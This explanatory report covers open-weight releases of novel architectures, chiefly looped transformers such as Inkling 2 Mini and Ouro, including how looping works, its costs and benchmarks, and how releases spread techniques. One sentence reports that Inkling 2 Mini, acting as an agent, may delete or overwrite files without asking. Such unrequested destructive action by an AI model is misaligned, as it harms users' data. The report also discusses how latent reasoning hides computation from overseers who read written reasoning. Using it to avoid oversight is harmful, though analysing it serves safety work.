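# Open-weight release of models with new architectures, and how their techniques spread

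## What a developer publishes with an open-weight model

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that a developer adjusts during training, and they hold nearly everything the model has learned. Someone with a copy can run the model on their own machines, train it further and study its internal workings. The developer has no practical way to take the copy back.

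Most open-weight models follow designs that other developers already know well. Occasionally, a developer publishes the weights of a model with a new architecture, meaning a new design for which operations the network performs, in what order, and with which parameters. Anyone who downloads such a model gets a usable product and a working example of the technique behind it.

The current case is the looped transformer, which applies some of its layers more than once to each piece of text, with the same weights each time. On 20 November 2026 Thinking Machines Lab, the American company led by Mira Murati, released Inkling 2 Mini, a looped model small enough to run on a laptop. Looping lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, and people who oversee AI systems depend partly on reading what models write. So it matters who adopts the technique and whether they needed the release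 to do it.

### How a transformer works

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It converts each token into a list of numbers, called the token's internal state, and passes that state through a stack of layers that each revise it. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) at a university in Abu Dhabi, describes, for example, a 32-billion-parameter model with a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens, a state of 5,120 numbers per token and 64 layers.

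Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network. Attention brings in information from earlier in the text. The layer computes a query, a key and a value from each token's state, each a shorter list of numbers. It compares the current token's query with the key of every token so far to get a score s for each. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to one (the weight of token j is exp(s_j) divided by the sum of all the exp(s)), and uses the weighted average of the values to update the current token's state. The feed-forward network then processes each token's state separately.

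After the last layer, the model converts the final state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Each run through the network is called a forward pass. An ordinary transformer with 64 layers applies all 64 to each token, however easy or hard the token is to predict. Effective depth is the number of layer applications, counting repeats. Looping, which runs the same layers more than once, increases effective depth without adding parameters.

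Keys and values for earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the software stores them in a KV cache in memory instead of computing them again. For each token, IFM's 32B model stores eight keys and eight values of 128 numbers each in each of its 64 layers, or 2 × 64 × 8 × 128 = 131,072 numbers. At two bytes per number, the cache for a text of the maximum length (524,288 tokens) takes up about 137 GB, while the weights take up 70 GB. Designers therefore put a lot of work into shrinking the cache. Raschka's *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* describes one popular method, latent attention, which compresses keys and values into a smaller representation before storing them.

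Many recent models are also mixtures of experts, in which a layer holds many alternative feed-forward networks, the experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. The first Inkling, which Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026, has 975 billion parameters and uses 41 billion per token. According to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026), its router picks six of 256 experts, and two shared experts always run. Using only some of the experts reduces computation but not memory use, because all 975 billion parameters have to be loaded, which takes 2 TB at 16 bits each. Model names often give the total and active parameter counts, so "36B-A4B" means 36 billion parameters with 4 billion active.

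A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. It helps because each pass runs through a fixed number of layers, and a result from the upper layers can't go back to the lower ones within the same pass. Once the model writes that result as a token, all the layers can work on it in the next pass. The text is also a record that a person or a monitoring program can read. A looped transformer does some of this reprocessing within a single forward pass, where the intermediate results stay as numbers. Researchers call this latent reasoning.

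### What each part of a release is good for

With the weights, a recipient can run the model offline, fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples), compress it, or record its internal states while it works, which a company's paid interface normally doesn't allow. They can also use it as a teacher for a smaller model, as Hugging Face suggests for the first Inkling, or remove parts of it. A Hugging Face user, tbmod, made *Inkling-mini-bf16*, a small file for testing software, by keeping 12 of that model's 66 layers and 16 of its 256 experts. Its maker warns that it produces gibberish, but it runs the same code as the full model. The weights don't reveal what data was used to train them or how many earlier attempts failed.

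The configuration file is a short text file that lists the model's dimensions, such as its number of layers, width, number of experts, and maximum text length. When IFM launched its K2 Horizon family in September 2026, Cornelißen (2026), in *K2 Horizon*, found the maximum text lengths in the configuration files because the announcement had left them out. But a list of dimensions doesn't explain how an unfamiliar operation works. The first Inkling, for example, has several features that Raschka had seen less often, such as short convolutions in every layer block, which mix each token's state with those of the tokens just before it. The file also doesn't include the developer's reasons for choosing 66 layers over 60, or show whether the choice made any difference.

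Weights can't be run without inference code, the program that carries out the model's operations in order. For a new architecture, this code is probably the most exact description of the technique, because it wouldn't run if any step were left vague. It can also specify details that few readers would guess from a report. For example, the model card for IFM's *K2-Horizon-MoVA-36B-A4B* recommends a setting that splits one of the router's calculations into two partitions, to preserve the arithmetic that the checkpoint depends on.

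The developer also publishes documentation, such as a model card, which is a summary page. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) from Thinking Machines Lab opens with the model's name, provider, release date, licence and intended uses. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found it much shorter than he expected from American labs. A technical report is longer and may give the developer's reasons, though the developer decides which ones to include. Raschka wanted to know why Nanbeige 4.2 3B, a small looped model, uses two passes through its layers. He found the information "a bit sparse" and had to rely on one section of the technical report.

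Few developers publish the remaining items: the training code, the data, and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training. Another team can use the code and data to repeat the run, or change one ingredient and measure the effect. Checkpoints let researchers find out when an ability or an unwanted behavior appeared during training. Repeating a run still requires a lot of computing power. IFM trained its 32B model on 22 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter per token, so rerunning the first training stage alone would take about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, or roughly three million hours on one H100, a standard AI chip of the mid-2020s.

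The licence determines what recipients may do with the released files. Apache 2.0, a standard software licence, lets recipients use, modify and redistribute them, including commercially. Other developers write their own terms. Cornelißen cites the Chinese model GLM-5.3, whose makers published its weights under a custom licence a few days before K2 Horizon came out.

Training a model well takes a recipe (the data mix, the schedules, the settings, the order of the stages) and the judgment to notice when a run is going wrong. Some of this knowledge isn't in any of the released files. *K2-Horizon* records more of it than most reports do. When IFM's team applied its recipe for mathematical reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to a late checkpoint of the 0.9B model, the variety of the model's outputs collapsed, so the team switched to alternating rounds of mathematics and coding.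 For the 3.7B and 7B models, training the coding specialist from a mathematics-trained checkpoint worked better than starting from the plain one. Long training on extended tasks made the small models prone to repeating themselves, so the team added a short corrective stage. The finished weights would not show these failed attempts, and a team without the report might spend weeks repeating each one. But IFM's timeline of the training leaves out the pauses between stages, when staff prepared data, ran side experiments and presumably made many of the decisions.

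### Inkling 2 Mini, K2 Horizon and a paper on its own

Thinking Machines Lab published Inkling 2 Mini's weights, which need about 20 GB of memory, and a model card. The company's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) also announced a variable-loop version for researchers, which can run with different numbers of passes and which the company had used to test how looping affects monitoring. According to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup* (2026), the release also included a drafter, a small add-on that speeds up the main model by proposing tokens ahead of it. Unsloth, a company that repackages open models, offers a converted copy, *Inkling-2-Mini-GGUF*, with an Apache 2.0 tag and instructions for three popular programs for running models, llama.cpp, vLLM and LM Studio.

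Thinking Machines Lab did not publish the training data, the training code or the intermediate checkpoints. Its *Training Data Documentation* predates this model and covers the company's data practices as a whole. It mentions public data, partners' data and synthetic data, totaling "trillions of tokens", but does not list the sources or break down the mix, so nobody could rebuild a dataset from it.

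IFM published much more with K2 Horizon. The release follows the definition of open source used by LLM360, an initiative for fully open models from the same circle of researchers, which covers a model's whole development history. "Open-weight" means only that the parameters are available, while "open source" should mean that others can also see how the developer made the model and try to reproduce it, although companies use the term loosely.

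| | Inkling 2 Mini | K2 Horizon | A paper alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Yes, plus a variable-loop research model | Yes, six models | No |
| Code to run the model | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Training data | A short general statement | 21.6 TB, plus programs to regenerate later-stage data | Rarely |
| Training code | No | Yes | Sometimes |
| Intermediate checkpoints | No | 380 | No |
| Training logs | No | 58 runs | Rarely |

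The K2 Horizon column is accurate as of November 2026, but it wasn't at launch. IFM released the models on 3 September, and when Cornelißen tried the links to the training datasets the next day, the server refused access. In the flagship's model card, IFM promised to release the data, training code and intermediate checkpoints later. Cornelißen called this a premature announcement rather than fraud, which seems fair, since the November report links to all three. But anyone who chose K2 Horizon in September because they could reproduce it would have been relying on that promise. The later-stage data is also available only as programs that generate it, and running them again probably won't produce the same text.

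A paper without weights gives other teams only equations, a description and the authors' own scores. These can be enough to reuse a technique. *K2-Horizon*, for example, credits the basic parts of its models, including the position encoding and the form of the feed-forward network, to papers by other groups. But if a reimplementation performs badly, a team with only the paper has a hard time telling whether the cause is a bug, a wrong setting, or a method that works less well than reported. With published weights and inference code, the team can feed the same sentence to its own program and the published one, then compare the numbers layer by layer. This exposes a bug in the architecture within minutes. It doesn't reveal mistakes in the training recipe, because the comparison only covers running the model.

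How much a developer discloses is separate from how much of it is new. K2 Horizon is by far the more open of the two releases, but someone who wants to build a looped transformer will learn more from Inkling 2 Mini.

### Degrees of architectural novelty

The term "new architecture" covers everything from a slightly wider network to a different way of computing. It is useful to distinguish three degrees of novelty, and a fairly good test is how much of the existing inference software a programmer has to change to run the model.

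At the lowest degree, the developer changes a setting. The operations are familiar and only their sizes or proportions differ, so the software needs only a new configuration file. One example is Laguna S 2.1, from the company poolside, a mixture of experts with 118 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active. Attention covers only recent tokens in 36 of its layers and the whole text in 12. Raschka calls the design "pretty standard". Other developers learn that this combination works at this size, which is useful, but they don't learn a new technique.

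A new component is a bigger change. The developer replaces one operation inside the layer, and the programmer has to write a new module for it but can leave the rest of the program as it was. Motif-3-Beta, a model with 314 billion parameters, uses a new form of latent attention that sorts the attention heads (parallel copies of the attention operation) into groups, learns a "noise" signal for each group and subtracts it. IFM's 36B-A4B model uses mixture-of-value attention, which extends the expert idea to the values in the attention step. It has 64 value experts, of which 4 are active per token.

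The highest degree is a new computation pattern, where the developer changes how often the layers run, or in what order. Nanbeige 4.2 3B sends each token through the same stack of 22 layers twice, for an effective depth of 44. The operations inside each layer can be ordinary, but the repetition breaks the assumption, common in inference software, that each layer runs once per token and needs one slot in the KV cache. According to *Ouro 2.6B mlx bf16*, a page by the hosting company Featherless for a looped research model from 2025, the model needs its own model file to run on Apple's MLX software, and this file manages the cache across repeated passes, among other things. Inkling 2 Mini, which runs its middle layers three times, is another example of a new computation pattern.

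These categories overlap somewhat. IFM took the depth, width and attention-head layout of its 32B model from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which looks like a plain change of settings. But it also replaced the normalisation step, which keeps the numbers in a state within a workable range, with its own grouped version, a modest new component. The software also needed changes. The model page *K2 Horizon 32B GGUF* directed early users to IFM's modified copy of llama.cpp because the standard version didn't support the model yet.

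Once the common programs can handle repeated layers, running a looped model with four passes instead of three takes only a change of setting, so its developer doesn't have to add software support. The first releases of a kind of model therefore make later ones easier to support, even if nobody copies their weights.

A higher degree also doesn't mean a more important technique. IFM reports that its 36B-A4B model nearly matches its 32B model, trained on the same data, with a seventh of the active parameters. That is a large reduction for a design with no new computation pattern, though the ordinary mixture of experts may account for most of it, since the comparison doesn't separate its effect from that of the new attention component. New computation patterns deserve special attention because they can change where the reasoning takes place, and so what an overseer can read.

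### The claim behind the concern

The case for worrying about a release like Inkling 2 Mini's rests on four claims: that publishing the weights leads other developers to use the technique; that the technique matters for safety, in looping's case because it makes models harder to oversee; that those developers would otherwise have had it much later or not at all; and that rules from governments or the developers themselves can help.

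The conclusion follows only if all four claims are true, and some could be true while others are false. Looping could be bad for oversight, but the release could still make no difference because research papers had already described how to do it. Or the release could matter a great deal because it spreads an idea, but the law could fail to cover that if it regulates only models.

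## How looped transformers work and what they cost

The largest gain for developers who adopt looping is in memory, because a looped model works like a deeper network without storing the extra layers. Looped models also do better on problems that take several steps, and they seem to need somewhat less training compute for the same quality. But they don't know more facts than ordinary models of their size, and they still do as much computation as the deeper network.

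### The loop, step by step

Many designs split the network into three parts, which Together AI's *Parcae* (2026), a research post on a looped model of that name, labels the prelude, the recurrent block and the coda. For each token, the model does the following:

1. The opening layers run once and produce a state e, a first reading of the token in its context.
2. A shared block of layers runs T times. If h(t) is the state after t passes, each pass computes h(t+1) = F(h(t), e), where F stands for the block and has the same weights every time.
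3. The closing layers run once on the final state, h(T), and turn it into probabilities for the next token.

With T = 1, this is an ordinary transformer. With T = 3, the block revises its own output twice before passing it to the closing layers. F includes attention, so on each pass a token can also use the revised states of earlier tokens. Because the same weights process both rough early states and nearly finished ones, training favours an operation that is useful at any stage.

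Some designs feed e back in at every pass, because each pass changes the state and after many passes little of the original text may be left in it. They either add e to the current state or join the two lists of numbers and multiply the result by a learned matrix that brings it back to the usual width. Other designs leave e out, so F depends on h(t) alone. This can work for a few passes because transformer layers add their revisions to the state instead of replacing it.

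A toy version with single numbers, h(t+1) = a × h(t) + b × e, shows what can go wrong. If a is 0.9 and b is 0, only about 0.5% of the starting value remains after 50 passes. If b is 0.1 instead, the state settles at e, wherever it started. If a is 1.1, the starting value grows more than a hundredfold over 50 passes.

Together AI found much the same behaviour in real models. Its researchers wrote each pass as a linear update, A × h(t) + B × e, plus the contribution of the attention and feed-forward networks, and then analysed only the matrix A. A's spectral radius is roughly the factor by which each further multiplication by A stretches a state in the long run. This radius reached 1 or more in the training runs that diverged and stayed below 1 in the successful ones. Parcae therefore uses a diagonal A in which every entry is the exponential of a negative number. This keeps each entry between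 0 and 1, so A can't cause runaway growth.

This explanation is incomplete because it leaves out attention and the feed-forward networks, and the team also needed several smaller fixes. But the constraint on A made the most difference. When the team converted a strong ordinary transformer to an earlier looped design without retuning it, training diverged. With only the constraint added, training succeeded, and the remaining fixes lowered the final loss (the model's prediction error) only from 2.97 to 2.95.

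### Designs from 2018 to 2026

The idea goes back to the Universal Transformer of 2018, which applies a single layer repeatedly. Older recurrent neural networks also reused their weights, but they carried a state from one word to the next, while the Universal Transformer repeats its layer over depth for each token. Raschka explains that the model can stop processing a token early. After each step, a small trained function gives the token a halting probability, and the token stops once the sum of these probabilities passes a threshold. If the threshold is 1 and the probabilities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, the token stops after the third step. An easier token might stop sooner, and a fixed maximum number of steps limits the computation for hard ones.

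In 2025, researchers in Tübingen, in Maryland and at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory trained Huginn, a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters, on 800 billion tokens. It has two opening layers, four shared layers that form the loop, and two closing layers. The opening layers' output, e, enters the loop at every pass. According to The Decoder's *Huginn*, the team drew the number of passes at random during training, from 1 to 64, with low numbers more common. This prepares the model to run at different depths, so the user can choose the number of passes. At 32 passes, the eight stored layers amount to 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layer applications.

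The software running Huginn can compare the next-token probabilities after two successive passes and stop when they barely differ, although the model has no trained halting function. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, level off after about eight passes, while scores on grade-school maths problems and programming tasks keep improving with more.

Mixture-of-Recursions, also from 2025, uses a router to determine how many passes each token gets, much like the router that picks experts in a mixture of experts. In one version, the router selects which tokens continue at every pass. In the other, it assigns each token one, two or three passes at the start. Both versions use the token's state in context, so the same word can get one pass in one sentence and three in another. In the published comparison, an ordinary transformer did best at the smallest size, 135 million parameters.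 At larger sizes Mixture-of-Recursions caught up and often did better, especially with small training budgets. It skips some computation, so it processes more text with the same compute, which may explain part of the gain.

Ouro, from ByteDance and several universities, was trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, nearly ten times Huginn's total. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models, one with 1.4 billion parameters in 24 layers and one with 2.6 billion in 48. Both run the whole stack four times, for 96 and 192 layer applications. Neither has separate opening and closing layers or feeds e back in. The team began training with eight passes, but the loss spiked and the gradients (the signals that adjust the weights) oscillated, so it cut this to four for the rest of the training.

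Ouro uses an exit gate to stop early. After pass t, the gate computes λ(t), the probability that a token that hasn't stopped yet stops now. The probability of stopping at exactly pass t is λ(t) × (1 − λ(1)) × … × (1 − λ(t−1)), and the last pass gets whatever probability is left. The token stops at the first pass where the running total of these probabilities reaches q, a threshold the user sets. If the gate gives 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 for the first three of four passes, the exit probabilities are 0.1, 0.27, 0.315 and 0.315, with running totals of 0.1, 0.37, 0.685 and 1. The token stops after the third pass if q = 0.5, and after the second if q = 0.3.

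If such a gate is trained only to minimise the average prediction loss of the four passes, weighted by their exit probabilities, it ends up always choosing the last pass. Later passes usually predict better, so the gate shifts weight towards the last one, which then gets more of the training signal and improves further. To prevent this, Zhu and colleagues added an entropy term that favours spreading probability across the passes. In a second stage, they froze the model and trained only the gate, using a target that depends on how much the latest pass lowered the loss.

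If that improvement is I, the target probability of continuing is 1 / (1 + exp(−50 × (I − 0.005))). An improvement of 0.05 gives a target of about 0.90, and an improvement of zero still gives about 0.44, so the gate never gets a clear signal to stop. It still works reasonably well. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, the 1.4B model reached 66% with an average of 2.5 passes, against 67.35% with all four. A simple rule that needs no gate training, stopping when the state has nearly stopped changing, came within one or two points of that. In practice, users may not save any computation, because the code released with Ouro computes all the passes before it selects an output, as Raschka noticed.

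Ouro's results also show that more passes aren't always better. The 2.6B reasoning model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 3% with one pass to 70% with three, then fell to 65% with four and 39% with eight. After the early phase, its training used at most four passes. Thinking Machines Lab's variable-loop model was trained with at most five passes, but kept improving on one test of serial reasoning up to ten.

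Ouro and Huginn represent the two main families, but they differ in several ways, so comparing the original models can't show which choice matters. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a mixture-of-experts version of each, with 8 billion parameters, on the same 500 billion tokens and with the same compute. The Huginn version, which has separate opening and closing layers and feeds e into every loop, did better overall. On two mathematics tests and a reading test, it came close to or beat an ordinary model with 112 separate layers.

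Nanbeige 4.2 3B, the small model from July 2026, is closer to Ouro, but its 22 layers always run twice. Its developers found that further passes brought only small gains and made training slower and less stable. They also got better results by training the looped model from scratch than by converting a finished model. But Maier (2026) reports in *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* that Z.ai, the Chinese company behind GLM-5.4, says looped models trained from scratch have tended to fall behind.

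Inkling 2 Mini repeats only its middle layers. *20 ГБ и ноутбук* (2026), a Russian news report, describes its 24 layers as four blocks of six. The first and last blocks run once and the two middle blocks run three times, for a total of 6 + 12 × 3 + 6 = 48 layer applications.

The model has 26.4 billion parameters and uses 3.4 billion of them for each token, or 5.4 billion counting repeated uses. The second and third passes through the middle layers therefore add 2 billion weight uses, or about 1 billion per pass. Looping doubled the effective depth but raised the number of weight uses by only about 60%. Part of the model, such as the output step that scores every token in the vocabulary, presumably lies outside the layers and runs only once.

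### What looping saves

A version of Inkling 2 Mini with 48 separate layers would need roughly 40 GB for its weights instead of 20 GB, so it wouldn't fit on a laptop with 32 GB of memory. Besides looping layers, Thinking Machines Lab shrank the model by storing most of the weights at about four bits each. It also kept only the 128 most-used of the original 384 experts in each layer, according to *TML 发布循环 Transformer 模型 Inkling 2 Mini，多项表现在 100B 以内领先*, a Chinese news report from IT之家.

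Looping saves no computation compared with an equally deep network without loops. Nanbeige 4.2 3B uses about as much computation per token as a model with 44 separate layers, both at inference and in training, where gradients must flow back through all 44 layer applications.

Looping also slows the model down. When one person runs a model on a laptop, speed depends mostly on how fast the chip can read weights from memory. For its speed comparison, Thinking Machines Lab assumed that the chip reads 614 GB per second, that each weight takes up two bytes, and that weights are read again on each pass. With 5.4 billion weight reads per token, the model could generate at most about 57 tokens per second, compared with about 90 if the middle layers ran only once. Looping therefore lowers the maximum speed by more than a third. The looped model is still faster than Qwen3.8 27B, an ordinary Alibaba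 model that uses all of its parameters for every token and could reach only about 11 tokens per second on the same assumptions.

The KV cache usually doesn't shrink either. On the second pass a layer receives a different state, so it computes different keys and values, and the software has to store both sets. If IFM's 32B model ran its 64 layers twice, its cache for a maximum-length text would grow from 137 GB to 274 GB, while the weights would still take up 70 GB. The cache can also limit context length on a laptop. kv.by's *Компания Thinking Machines Lab выпустила ИИ-модель Inkling 2 Mini* warns that a Mac with 32 GB can run Inkling 2 Mini but may not have room for the full context of a million tokens.

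Zhu and colleagues found that Ouro needs a separate cache for each of its four passes while it reads a prompt, but not while it writes its answer. Sharing the caches during reading lowered its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, by more than ten points. During writing, keeping only the last pass's keys and values cut the cache to a quarter of its size and left the GSM8K score almost unchanged (78.85 instead of 78.92), though the score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fell from 82.4 to 80.4. Keeping only the first pass's cache lowered the GSM8K score to 18.7. Nanbeige's developers also tried sharing a cache between passes, but their model got worse, so they released the version with separate caches.

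Looping therefore suits a single user with a laptop better than a company that serves thousands of people at once. The company loads one copy of the weights for all of them, but has to keep a cache for each conversation and pay for all the computation. If large providers adopt looping, they will probably do so because it makes models better for a given amount of compute.

### Does looping make better models?

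Many comparisons hold the number of parameters fixed, which favours the looped model because it does several times as much computation per token. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) tests many variants this way, including repeating only the attention or only the feed-forward network, and running each layer several times before moving on to the next. Quality improved with up to 16 passes for every variant and model size. This is useful when memory is limited, but the amount of data was also fixed, so the looped models used more compute. A larger model or more data might have been a better use of that compute.

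Ouro's results have the same problem, along with a few others. Zhu and colleagues compared its base models, before the final fine-tuning for reasoning, with much larger ones from Alibaba's Qwen3 family (scores in %):

| Test | Ouro 1.4B | Qwen3 4B | Ouro 2.6B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 67.4 | 73.2 | 74.6 | 76.6 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 71.0 | 71.0 | 80.5 | 77.7 |
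| GSM8K (school maths) | 78.9 | 72.9 | 81.6 | 83.1 |
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 82.4 | 59.6 | 90.9 | 62.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74.4 | 77.4 | 78.7 | 84.8 |

These are strong results for models a third the size of their rivals, and Ouro had far less training data, 7.7 trillion tokens against 36 trillion. But with four passes, the 1.4B model uses the equivalent of more than 5 billion weights per token, so it does more computation than Qwen3 4B. The data also differed in kind, as the last stages of Ouro's training were rich in mathematics, code and worked solutions, which could account for much of the gap on MATH500.

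Ouro's lead is also less clear for the versions trained to reason at length. Ouro 2.6B beats Qwen3 8B 76.4 to 75.3 on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level science and maths problems, and 53.7 to 48.0 on SuperGPQA, which covers graduate subjects. It loses 50.3 to 66.7 on AIME 2025. It is fair to call the model "competitive with models two or three times its size", but it is hard to say how much of this comes from looping.

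Parcae gives a cleaner comparison, because Together AI trained both the looped and ordinary models on the same data. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. At 770 million parameters, looping reduced perplexity from 13.08 to 12.49. An ordinary model with 1.3 billion parameters did better still, at 11.95. On a collection of standard tests, though, the 770M looped model scored 25.07, nearly matching the 1.3B ordinary model's 25.45 with 40% fewer parameters.

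Together AI also held training compute fixed, so each extra pass meant less training text. Up to a point, adding passes lowered the loss despite the reduction in text, and the best number of passes grew with the compute budget. At equal compute, looped models did better than ordinary models of the same size. This comparison leaves out larger ordinary models, which a developer with enough memory could choose.

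*SMELT* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University, ByteDance and elsewhere, examines that option with a design that runs the middle half of a mixture-of-experts model twice. To offset the extra pass, the team narrowed each token's state, which reduced the computation in every layer. This also removed parameters, so the team added experts to restore the total, and it adjusted the attention heads to keep the KV cache about the same size. The looped and ordinary models then had closely matched compute per token, parameters and cache.

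The team trained models at four sizes, up to 54 billion parameters (not counting the token tables), and fitted a curve of loss against compute for each architecture. To reach the same loss, the looped design needed 6.8% to 18.0% less training compute. Its advantage was largest on code, and grew with longer texts and more worked examples in the prompt. This is probably the best evidence for a design like Inkling 2 Mini's, which also loops the middle half of its layers, but three times instead of twice.

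A saving of 7% to 18% is worthwhile on a training run that costs tens of millions of dollars, but it is much smaller than Ouro's table suggests. It is also consistent with earlier work described in *Tying the Loop* (2026), a paper on sharing experts between layers. In that work, other researchers fitted scaling laws to fully looped models and found that each extra pass adds much less performance than an extra block with its own weights. So a developer with plenty of memory loses some performance by looping, and recovers it only by using the saved parameters well, as the SMELT team did by adding experts.

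No such controlled test exists for Inkling 2 Mini itself. Thinking Machines Lab reports 48.2% on DeepSWE v1.1, a test of software engineering, and 46.5% on version 2.2 of the Vals Index, both ahead of every other open-weight model with fewer than 100 billion parameters. Qwen3.8 27B does better on some other coding tests. Thinking Machines Lab also names weaknesses. *20 ГБ и ноутбук* reports that larger models beat Inkling 2 Mini on some difficult reasoning tasks and that it isn't the best choice for long conversations with many instructions at once. According to kv.by, when it works as an agent it may delete or overwrite files without asking, and it can get stuck repeating itself, especially when debugging.

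An independent test also found Inkling 2 Mini efficient. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) gives it a score of 20 on the company's Intelligence Index, the same as Qwen3.8 27B. Inkling 2 Mini has about a fifth of the active parameters but generated 38% more tokens, around 152,000 per task against 110,000. Artificial Analysis estimates that Qwen3.8 27B used 2.8 times as much compute. Multiplying active parameters by output tokens gives a ratio of about 3.6 (27 × 110 against 5.4 × 152), so the estimate presumably counts something besides output tokens. Inkling 2 Mini cost $0.59 per task instead of $3.53 and took 9 minutes instead of 38.

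Most of this advantage can't come from looping. Inkling 2 Mini gets down to 3.4 billion active parameters by using only a few experts per token, whereas Qwen3.8 27B isn't a mixture of experts. Looping then raises Inkling 2 Mini's count to 5.4 billion. Looping's contribution would be whatever the extra passes add to the score, which this comparison doesn't isolate. The company's claim that looping gets to the right answer "with fewer tokens" may well be true compared with the same model run without loops, but Inkling 2 Mini still writes more tokens than its closest rival. People who don't need to run a model themselves have better options, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which scores 28 on the same index for $0.15 per task.

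### Reasoning and stored facts

A model stores facts in its parameters, and looping adds no parameters. Zhu and colleagues tested whether looping still lets a model memorise more, using invented biographies that each listed a person's gender, birth date, university, subject and employer. Because the details were random, a model could only know them by memorising them, and the team could calculate how many bits it had stored. They trained small models, with 1 million to 40 million parameters, on between 20,000 and 500,000 biographies. The models stored about two bits per parameter with or without loops. If the same rate holds for larger models, a model with 1.4 billion parameters could store about 350 MB of facts, no matter how many times its layers run.

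Looping seems to help models combine facts. To answer "Who is the teacher of the instructor of A?", a model has to find A's instructor, B, and then look up B's teacher. In an ordinary transformer, the second lookup has to happen in a later layer than the first. If the fact about B is stored only in an early layer, the state has already passed that layer by the time the model identifies B. In a looped model, the state returns to that layer on the next pass, so the lookup can succeed. Zhu and colleagues suspect that looped models work roughly this way. In their tests with three-step questions of this kind, looped models learned the task from fewer examples than an unlooped model of the same size.

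The effect was larger with arithmetic. The models had to evaluate nested expressions modulo 23 (keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23) without writing any intermediate steps. On expressions with 24 operations, a model with two layers got 7.5% right. Running the same two layers six times raised this to 78.0%. A model with 12 separate layers, which does the same amount of computation with six times as many layer weights, got 34.8%. Sharing weights seems to help here because the task is repetitive, and a looped model has to learn one step that works everywhere instead of 12 different ones. But the result depends on how many layers are in the loop. Three layers run four times got 92.2% right, while six layers run twice got 35.1%, hardly better than the 12 separate layers.

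A theoretical result in the same paper suggests why a few passes might be enough to follow a long chain of facts. Suppose a model must determine whether a chain of links connects two items in a network of facts. If each pass can join every pair of neighbouring links, the model finds all connections up to two links long after the first pass, four after the second and eight after the third. The number of passes grows with the logarithm of the chain's length, whereas a method that follows one link at a time needs a step for each link. The proof assumes a simplified network with a very wide state and attention in both directions, so it doesn't show that Ouro works this way.

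Other groups found the same split between facts and reasoning. *Beyond Parameters*, a June 2025 paper described by Raschka, found that repeating layers left the amount of memorised information almost unchanged but improved results on multi-step maths problems. Thinking Machines Lab saw a similar pattern in its variable-loop model. More passes improved scores on GraphWalks, where the model must trace connections through a large network described in the prompt, and on MRCR, which tests whether it can find the right passage in a long conversation. They made no difference on SimpleQA Verified and three other tests of factual knowledge.

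The 1.4B Ouro model's score on MMLU, which is largely a test of knowledge, rises from 41% with one pass to 67% with four. The extra passes probably help the model retrieve knowledge it has already stored rather than let it store more, because Ouro's training mostly used four passes and stopping after one leaves the computation unfinished. With all four passes, it still scores six points below Qwen3 4B, as one would expect from a model with about a third of the parameters.

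A practical way for a small looped model to get facts right is to look them up. Inkling 2 Mini is no better than other models of its size on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual accuracy, but it leads similar open-weight models on BrowseComp and DeepSearchQA, where a model has to search for the answers.

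## How a release changes what other developers can build

A released looped model can help other developers in five ways. They can run or fine-tune it, convert it into a different model, rebuild its design, reuse the software that supports it, or learn from it that looping works at a certain size. Only the first two require its weights. The estimates of computing time below are for H100 chips and use the earlier rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, counting repeated layers.

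| Route | What it needs | Skill | Compute and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run or fine-tune the model | Weights, inference code, a licence that allows it | Ordinary programming; more for fine-tuning | A laptop for Inkling 2 Mini, eight large chips for GLM-5; hours to days |
| Convert or distil it | Weights and inference code | Research engineering | About two days on one chip for a 1.4B model; far more for a large one |
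| Rebuild the design | A report; configuration and code help | Experience of training models from scratch | About 1,000 to 8,000 chip-hours for a small research model; probably months of work |
| Inherit software support | Inference code, or support in common programs | Little | Minutes, instead of days or weeks of programming |
| Learn that it works | Results that other developers believe | Judgment about what to copy | Nothing, until the developer acts on it |

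### Running and fine-tuning

Users need to understand very little to run a released model. GLM-5 from Z.ai, an ordinary transformer with about 750 billion parameters, is released under the permissive MIT licence. Its model card, *GLM-5*, includes a command that starts it on eight chips. The hardware is expensive, but a competent administrator could probably do the rest in a day. According to Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA*, the financial company Revolut has 2,000 engineers programming with a successor, GLM-5.3, on its own servers.

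Fine-tuning takes more skill, because someone has to collect suitable examples and check that the model hasn't lost other abilities. Some companies do it as a business. Multiverse Computing (2026) compresses GLM models, tunes them for particular chips, tests them for security problems and political bias, and fine-tunes them to correct the problems it finds. On 2 December it announced that it would get early access to new GLM models, so it can start this work before most other developers.

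Developers can fine-tune an open-weight model without learning anything about its architecture, and the result keeps that architecture. A bank that fine-tunes a looped model, for example, gets another looped model. The number of looped models in use can therefore grow much faster than the number of teams able to design one.

### Changing a looped model after its release

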